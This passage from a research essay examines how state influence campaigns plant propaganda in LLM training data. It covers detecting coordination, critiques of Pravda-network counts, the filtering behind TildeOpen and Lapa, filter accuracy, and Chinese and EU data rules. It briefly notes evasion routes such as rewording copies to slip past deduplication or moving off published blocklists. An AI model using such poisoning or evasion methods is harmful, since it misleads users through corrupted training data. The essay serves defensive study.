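Below that level, the chances of a false alarm and of missing the group add up to at least 34%. With 100 coordinated accounts among 100,000, the limit is about 0.37, but the fast methods that Iannucci and colleagues analyse need a μ of about 3.2, because a test near the limit would have to search an enormous number of possible groups. With 1,000 coordinated accounts, the limit falls to 0.10 and the fast methods need 0.14. A small group that avoids acting in step may therefore be undetectable from timing alone.

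The value of p depends on how independent accounts are assumed to behave normally. Iannucci and colleagues tried four such assumptions on 26 known influence operations, looking separately at seven kinds of activity in each, such as sharing a link or using a hashtag.

| Pattern the researchers treated as normal | Cases in which detection should be easy |
|---|---|
| All accounts are active at some time in the same overall period | 84% |
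| Each account has its own active period | 81% |
| Each account has its own active days and usual hours | 54% |
| Interest in each post, link or hashtag rises and falls | 36% |

With the same data, changing only the definition of normal behaviour more than halved the number of easy cases. Under the last assumption, a real campaign can look normal, because if its members are the only people who shared a link, their timing becomes the normal pattern for that link.

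A striking cluster on a network diagram is weak evidence of a campaign, because software that looks for tightly connected groups almost always finds some. Under the assumption about usual hours, Iannucci and colleagues identified 51 cases in which the operation should have been undetectable. One method still found an unusually dense group in 47 of them, but only 15 of those groups contained clearly more of the known accounts than a random selection would.

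In theory, combining M independent kinds of evidence of equal strength reduces the smallest detectable μ by a factor of √M, so four kinds would halve it. The actual gain was smaller because different members of an operation took part in different activities.

A combined score can also mislead, as *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) shows with Rybar, a Russian-language Telegram channel. Rybar's posts were the most alike in meaning during most of the events studied, but it had the lowest combined score of any Telegram source. The paper cites this as a reason not to rely on a single measure. However, Russian grammar raised Rybar's score for varied vocabulary, and its Russian words could hardly match those of English channels. Its low combined score may therefore reflect its language more than whether it coordinates with anyone.

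Most of this research uses social media accounts, and websites in a training corpus offer less evidence. A crawler records when it saved a page, which may be months after publication. Deduplication then removes the copies that would show which sites published the same text. An auditor looking for coordination is more likely to find it in the raw archive than in the finished corpus.

### Shared hosting, owners and names

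Websites that look unrelated may share technical details. *The Information Laundromat* rates a shared Google Analytics ID, the code that sends a site's visitor figures to a particular account, as strong evidence of a connection. Two sites that also share a specific security certificate probably have the same management. A shared internet address is weaker evidence, because many sites use protection services such as Cloudflare, which hide their real addresses. These services can also give unrelated customers the same certificate.

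Shared ownership is not evidence of manipulation. A chain of local newspapers may use one analytics account, one page design and the same articles in 50 towns. The technical evidence from VIGINUM, the French agency, likewise shows who built the Pravda sites but not what the operators want chatbots to say.

A shared name is weaker evidence of coordination than a shared server. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi started with any web address containing "pravda", then compiled a list of 306 domains and searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for them. He reports nearly 2 million matching documents for 2024, but also 879,992 for 2020, three years before the Pravda network launched its first sites under that name. A third of the documents were in Slovak and another third in Ukrainian.

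The search probably counted unrelated newspapers, because Pravda is also the name of a Slovak daily and Ukrainska Pravda is one of Ukraine's best-known news sites. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the documents as "hardcore propaganda". Even that figure may be too high, because he compared documents with phrases such as "Nazi regime in Kyiv", which also appear in articles that debunk the claim.

He also found the domains in 30 documents per million in the high-quality part of Nvidia's Nemotron corpus, compared with two per million in the low-quality part. He takes this as a sign that filters are poor at catching subtle propaganda. But a filter that selects for professional writing would produce the same result if many of the documents came from real newspapers.

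### Leaked and filed documents

Documents can show what someone intended, which similar text and shared servers can't. Monsanto's emails, Clock Tower X's contract and the Social Design Agency's plans all describe an aim in the words of people who were pursuing it. Documents can still mislead, because a contractor may promise a client more than it can deliver, and whoever leaks a file may leave out others. A plan also doesn't show that anyone carried it out.

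Instructions that operators publish by accident are harder to dismiss, but they need careful reading. Icard and colleagues used a language model to search CopyCop's articles for leftover text of this kind. It flagged 115 articles with comments on the instructions, 81 in which the writer claimed a role such as an "expert with over 30 years of experience", and 42 with stray English. Together these are about 9% of the collection. The researchers did not check the model's results against human judgements, and they describe the counts as approximate.

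The comments on instructions are by far the best evidence, because some include political orders. Most of the claims to expertise came from one website and concerned data breaches and online scandals. One example of stray English, "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", could easily be the stock text of a newsletter sign-up box. Such leftovers suggest that a machine wrote the page, but many content farms with no political aim also publish machine-written pages.

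False alarms would be a serious problem in any search of a whole corpus, because campaigns are rare. If one in 1,000 groups of similar websites belonged to a campaign, a detector that caught 90% of campaigns and wrongly flagged 5% of the other groups would flag about 55 innocent groups for every real campaign it found. Text matching, timing and shared hosting are therefore best used to decide where to look. Naming a culprit requires documents or several independent kinds of technical evidence.

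### Broadcasters, campaigners and press offices

The three required criteria for deliberate manipulation (intention, common direction and resources) work well for CopyCop. Several respectable activities are harder to place.

A public broadcaster such as the BBC has the resources and common direction to run a coordinated campaign, but its intention is harder to judge. All journalists want readers to believe their reports, so a loose definition of intent would count the whole press as a manipulation campaign. It makes more sense to ask whether someone decided the conclusion before the reporting began. Li and colleagues used the State Media Monitor database, which sorts outlets into seven levels of control. They merged the three most controlled levels into one group and the other four into another. An outlet near the dividing line can change groups even if its archive stays the same, as the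 agency behind Voice of America did in 2025.

Advocacy groups choose their conclusions in advance and usually say so. A large charity that publishes reports against smoking meets all three criteria, as the tobacco companies' research programme did. The two differ in honesty and in whether they disclose who is speaking. Readers who know the source can discount a report, but a model may learn from one paragraph of it without seeing the charity's name.

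At an edit-a-thon, volunteers meet to write Wikipedia articles on a neglected subject, such as women in science. The organisers choose the subject but not what the volunteers conclude from the sources, so most edit-a-thons fall outside the definition. An event at which the organisers told everyone how to describe a disputed border would fall inside it, even if they advertised the event openly.

Ordinary public relations usually meets the criteria too. A company pays for a press release, decides what it says, and puts its name on it. Concealment may come later, when a newspaper prints the text without mentioning the company. Portland's undisclosed Wikipedia edits were different because, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, the firm itself used middlemen to hide the payment. Portland denies this. Concealment often affects how people judge a campaign more than the three required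 criteria do.

No sharp line separates coordinated text from ordinary bias. *Attentional DoS* (2026) notes that some researchers now measure coordination as a matter of degree rather than as present or absent. This approach suits training text. Ten newspapers that reprint a government's script are closely coordinated, ten that follow the same style guide are slightly coordinated, and ten that happen to share a prejudice are not coordinated.

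### Is "manipulation" a label for opponents' speech?

Critics can fairly object that people call persuasion "manipulation" when a rival does it and "public information" when their own side does. flyingpenguin's blog post *State media control influences LLMs just look at George Washington* argues that every criterion in the *Nature* article on Chinese state media also applies to American narratives in English. Its example is a false story about George Washington, which it says the American state has promoted through textbooks, monuments, official histories and prestigious newspapers.

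The choice of whom to investigate strengthens the objection, because researchers who look mainly at Russia and China will mainly find campaigns from those countries. The 26 influence operations that Pantè and colleagues studied came from 16 countries. The United States was not among them, even though its military ran fake accounts during the pandemic. Twitter attributed and published the operations, so the collection reflects what one American company found and chose to release. Iannucci and colleagues, who used the same 26, suspect that better-hidden operations are missing. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's monitoring dashboard tracks Russian state media, and StratCom, which studied the Latvian election, is accredited by NATO.

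The criteria concern what publishers do, not which side they are on. Applied consistently, they cover Israel's contract with Clock Tower X, Monsanto's ghostwriting and a vaccination drive as well as CopyCop. One check is to swap the countries' names and see whether the evidence still leads to the same conclusion. For example, a list of political instructions to a language model should count equally as proof whether it praises Putin or an American president.

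The Washington example partly fails this check. Waight and colleagues started from articles they had attributed to central directives, including scripts that at least 30 newspapers printed on a single day. Many American authors, school boards and newspapers can repeat a national myth without orders from anyone, and that would be ordinary bias even if the myth were false. But the blog is right that researchers should look. They could match the wording of White House statements and federal histories against an English corpus, as Waight and colleagues did in Chinese, and then check which matching articles credit the government. American federal documents are generally free of copyright, so the web probably contains many copies.

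## Do planted text and ordinary bias need different remedies?

A developer who finds one-sided text in a corpus can remove some of it or add text from other sources. Removal suits a campaign, because the planted text is in particular websites and articles. It is little use against ordinary bias, because a developer can't leave out millions of writers without losing most of the corpus. Adding text suits ordinary bias better, because those writers won't publish more to restore the old balance, as a campaign's operators might.

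Suppose a corpus has k planted passages on a subject and m others. If a filter removes a fraction a of the planted passages and a fraction b of the others, the planted share becomes

k(1 − a) / (k(1 − a) + m(1 − b))

A filter lowers the share of planted text only if it removes planted text at a higher rate than honest text. Adding sources lowers the share by increasing the amount of honest text. If that amount doubles, operators who can double their planted text with cheap machine translation can bring the share back to where it was.

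### How TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian text

The Latvian company Tilde made TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe in *TildeOpen LLM* how they tried to keep Russian propaganda out of the model's training data, most of which came from public web datasets such as FineWeb 2 and CulturaX.

The developers began by blocking whole websites, using public lists and their own. The lists covered outlets that the EU has banned and, according to the paper, the Pravda network. The remaining Russian text contained a good deal of anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the developers sorted the Russian text into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, which groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made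 up about 5% of the Russian documents.

The developers' best argument for the topic filter is that Russian web text on some subjects is one-sided partly because Russian law restricts the opposing view. Since March 2022, Russians who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison, and another law restricts what they may publish about LGBT rights. The developers also claim that the Pravda network was aimed at chatbots, but this argument doesn't depend on that. However, it also applies to other countries that punish dissent. The corpus includes 35.6 billion tokens of Turkish, and Turkey has jailed many journalists, yet the developers filtered only Russian by topic.

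Bergmanis and colleagues also say that EU sanctions required them to exclude the banned outlets. The two EU regulations they cite prohibit broadcasting and distributing those outlets' content, which may not cover training a model on it. Both date from 2022, before the first sites named Pravda opened, so any ban on those sites must have come later or from a national regulator.

Nobody has published a measurement of the filtering's effect. That would require training a second model without the filter, and training the first took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. The developers did not test the model for political bias, and they warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda. Tilde was more confident in its press release, carried by WindPress, which described the filtering as "protecting the model from hostile influences".

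A suitable test now exists. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a benchmark from the Estonian Language Institute that covers 14 categories of Russian narrative. Models answer neutral, biased and malicious questions in English, Estonian and Russian, without web search. Tilde could train two small models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered, give both the same assistant training and compare their scores on the benchmark.

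### Was TildeOpen the first?

Bergmanis and colleagues write that, as far as they know, no one had used such an approach to train a language model before. Their model is at least an early example. Tilde says it began training the model in March 2025 and released it in September.

However, another team had described a similar filter before Tilde's paper appeared. Lapa, which Lviv Polytechnic and its partners presented later in 2025, is a Ukrainian model built on Google's Gemma 3. Its lead, Yuriy Paniv, explains in dev.ua's *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3* that his team collected propaganda claims paired with factual replies, some from the fact-checking project VoxCheck, and generated more with other models. They used these to build a classifier and removed the pretraining text it flagged as propaganda.

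Political filtering of training text predates both projects. A March 2024 draft of a Chinese standard for training data already treated censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety, according to *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The draft doesn't prove that any developer complied. Tilde may still have been the first to filter a foreign government's propaganda out of pretraining data.

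Lapa LLM's website says tests show its filtering works, but gives no figures. In Kamińska and Klynina's comparison, Lapa did worse than the original Gemma on detailed Russian prompts, though the comparison didn't isolate the filter's effect. The filter covered only the 35 billion tokens that Paniv's team added, so it couldn't affect the trillions Google had already used to train Gemma. But Lapa's developers have published their classifier and their sorted pretraining text in *Release of SOTA Ukrainian LLM and Datasets*, so outsiders can check what kinds of text the classifier flags.

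### What filters miss and what they remove by mistake

Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, tested how well a list of propaganda sites finds pages that support Russian narratives. In January 2024 they searched Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo in nine languages for 20 such narratives. Trained coders read 2,183 of the resulting pages and judged that 388 supported the narrative searched for.

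The researchers merged four public lists of propaganda sites. The combined list flagged 35% of the supportive pages, and only 43% of the pages it flagged were supportive. They also asked language models to judge each page's text, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best overall. The figures below for other pages removed and for the remaining share are calculated from the published rates.

| Filter | Supporting pages removed | Other pages removed | Supporting share of what remains |
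|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| List of propaganda sites | 35% | about 10% | about 13% |
| GPT-5.4 reading each page | 69% | about 6% | about 7% |

These shares come from search results for contentious queries and would be far lower in a training corpus. The test is also slightly unfair, because the list is meant to block certain publishers rather than certain opinions. Of the 251 pages it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions fail to hurt Russia and backfire on Europe. Nothing suggests that Russia was involved in the commentary, so a filter that removed it would be deleting an ordinary opinion because the Kremlin shares it.

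Domain lists miss planted text when other sites copy it. Only 12% of the documents that matched official Chinese wording came from known government or news domains. Reading the text itself can find such copies, but someone has to decide what counts as support. A third coder had to settle 25% of the cases on whether Russia's economy is stable despite sanctions, compared with 5% on whether the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology. The smaller language models often treated any page on the subject as supportive, so using one as a filter would delete good reporting along with the propaganda.

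Filtering by topic has the same fault by design. TildeOpen's topic filter presumably removed reports by exiled Russian journalists along with state news about the same battles, so a and b would be close and the planted share of the remaining text would hardly change. The filter does reduce how much Russian-language text of either kind the model learns from. That may be sensible for a model that can learn about the war from 33 other languages, but it would create a data void in a model trained only on Russian. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, such as forum discussions.

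### Who decides what counts as propaganda?

China regulates training data through a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. Companies that offer chatbots to the public in China must check a sample from each source before collecting data from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", they may not use the source. They must also filter all remaining training data.

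The list of prohibited content includes terrorism, ethnic discrimination and harmful falsehoods, which many governments would want to remove. It also includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. If 6% of a newspaper's articles criticised the Communist Party, the other 94% could be excluded as well. According to the introduction to the English translation, it is unclear how strictly the authorities can enforce this because competition among Chinese AI companies is so fierce.

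The standard recommends keywords, classifiers and manual checks, much the same tools that Tilde and Lapa use, but its rule for using them is different. Outsiders can at least check Tilde's criterion, which is whether a law has silenced one side of a dispute, while under the standard officials decide what counts as "harming the national image". Applying Tilde's rule to every language would make it harder to dismiss as one side's censorship.

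### More languages, fewer copies

TildeOpen's developers also dealt with a kind of ordinary bias, the shortage of text in small languages. They repeated the available text up to about two and a half times, which turned 9.8 billion tokens of Latvian into 22.9 billion. They also gave the languages equal shares at the beginning and end of training. In a small test, professional editors found fewer than one error per 100 words in TildeOpen's Latvian, compared with three for EuroLLM, another European model, and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. The developers did not test how much the repetition contributed to this result.

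This extra weight does nothing to stop a campaign and may help one, because any planted Latvian article that got past the filters would also have counted more than twice. Developers who give a small language extra weight therefore have more reason to check where its text comes from.

Deduplication helps with both problems, since it removes Wikipedia's template-made articles as well as a campaign's copies. TildeOpen's developers discarded a document if more than half its paragraphs largely repeated text they had already processed. Their English collection was too big for this, so they relied on whatever deduplication the datasets' creators had done. A campaign can reword or translate each copy to try to avoid deduplication, which ordinary writers have no reason to do.

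### Licensed news, source labels and blocked search results

AI companies can pay for recent articles from independent publishers that block crawlers. Licensing increases m with reporting that a campaign can't cheaply imitate, and reduces the ordinary bias from losing those publishers. But small developers may be unable to afford it, and licensing only large English newspapers would do little for languages such as Uyghur.

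Source labels record where each document came from. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards* reports that another Chinese standard, adopted in April 2025, requires developers to label their training data with details such as web addresses and the names of organisations. Developers can use these labels to count how much text a publisher supplied and leave that text out of the next model's training data. The labels are equally useful for finding ordinary imbalances between countries or outlets.

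A developer could also put the publisher's name at the top of each document during training, so that the model learns each claim with its source. Either way, the label identifies the true source only if the web address does. A state news article on a biotech company's site would be labelled with the company's name, and the Hanover Institute's site names its sponsor in a footer that text extraction may discard.

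Blocking sources at retrieval is quicker than any of these. DFRLab notes that a chatbot's operator can block a domain when the chatbot searches the web. Further training on ordinary text weakened some planted behaviours in experiments, so DFRLab goes too far in saying that only a full retraining can fix text already in the model. Still, an operator can reverse a mistaken block the next day, while a newspaper wrongly left out of training is missing until the next model. Like other domain lists, retrieval blocks miss unlisted sites, which may carry the same claims.

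### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's form. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, although enforcement for some models starts in 2027.

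Compliance has been slow. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Ireland, had assessed 39 summaries and found 20 still missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The summaries mostly got a C for transparency and a C− to D for usefulness, because they lacked detail. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later put the count at 80. It also cites the news site Euractiv as reporting that the AI Office is investigating whether companies comply, and that those that don't risk fines.

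Even a complete summary would reveal little about propaganda. ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* explains that companies must describe in general terms, without revealing trade secrets, how they remove content that is illegal under EU law. Describing other data processing is optional. Most propaganda is legal, so companies can apparently omit whether they filter political text. The rules also require less detail about licensed data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, so the public may learn little about the independent news that a company has paid for.

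EU sanctions and American disclosure law apply to publishers and their agents, not specifically to training, and neither addresses ordinary bias. Sanctions give developers an official list of outlets to exclude, but mirror sites and copies get around it. Filings under the American law on foreign agents also identify sites, such as those of Clock Tower X, that a developer can then block or label, but the law doesn't require AI companies to read the filings.

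### How much can outsiders check?

Some developers say more than others about their precautions. OpenAI and Mistral describe theirs only in general terms, and outsiders can't see what their filters removed. Tilde has disclosed much more, though not all at once. OSAI Index's *TildeOpen*, an entry in a public comparison of how open AI models are, notes that the model's page linked to its data sources without explaining how Tilde had filtered them. The model's paper later described the filtering steps.

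A campaign could read a published list of blocked domains and move to new ones, but if the list is secret, nobody can find the honest newspapers on it. Tonneau and colleagues faced a similar problem, since someone could use their labelled pages to write propaganda that evades detection. They give the dataset only to researchers who apply and agree to conditions. AI companies could offer auditors their blocklists and samples of deleted text on the same terms.
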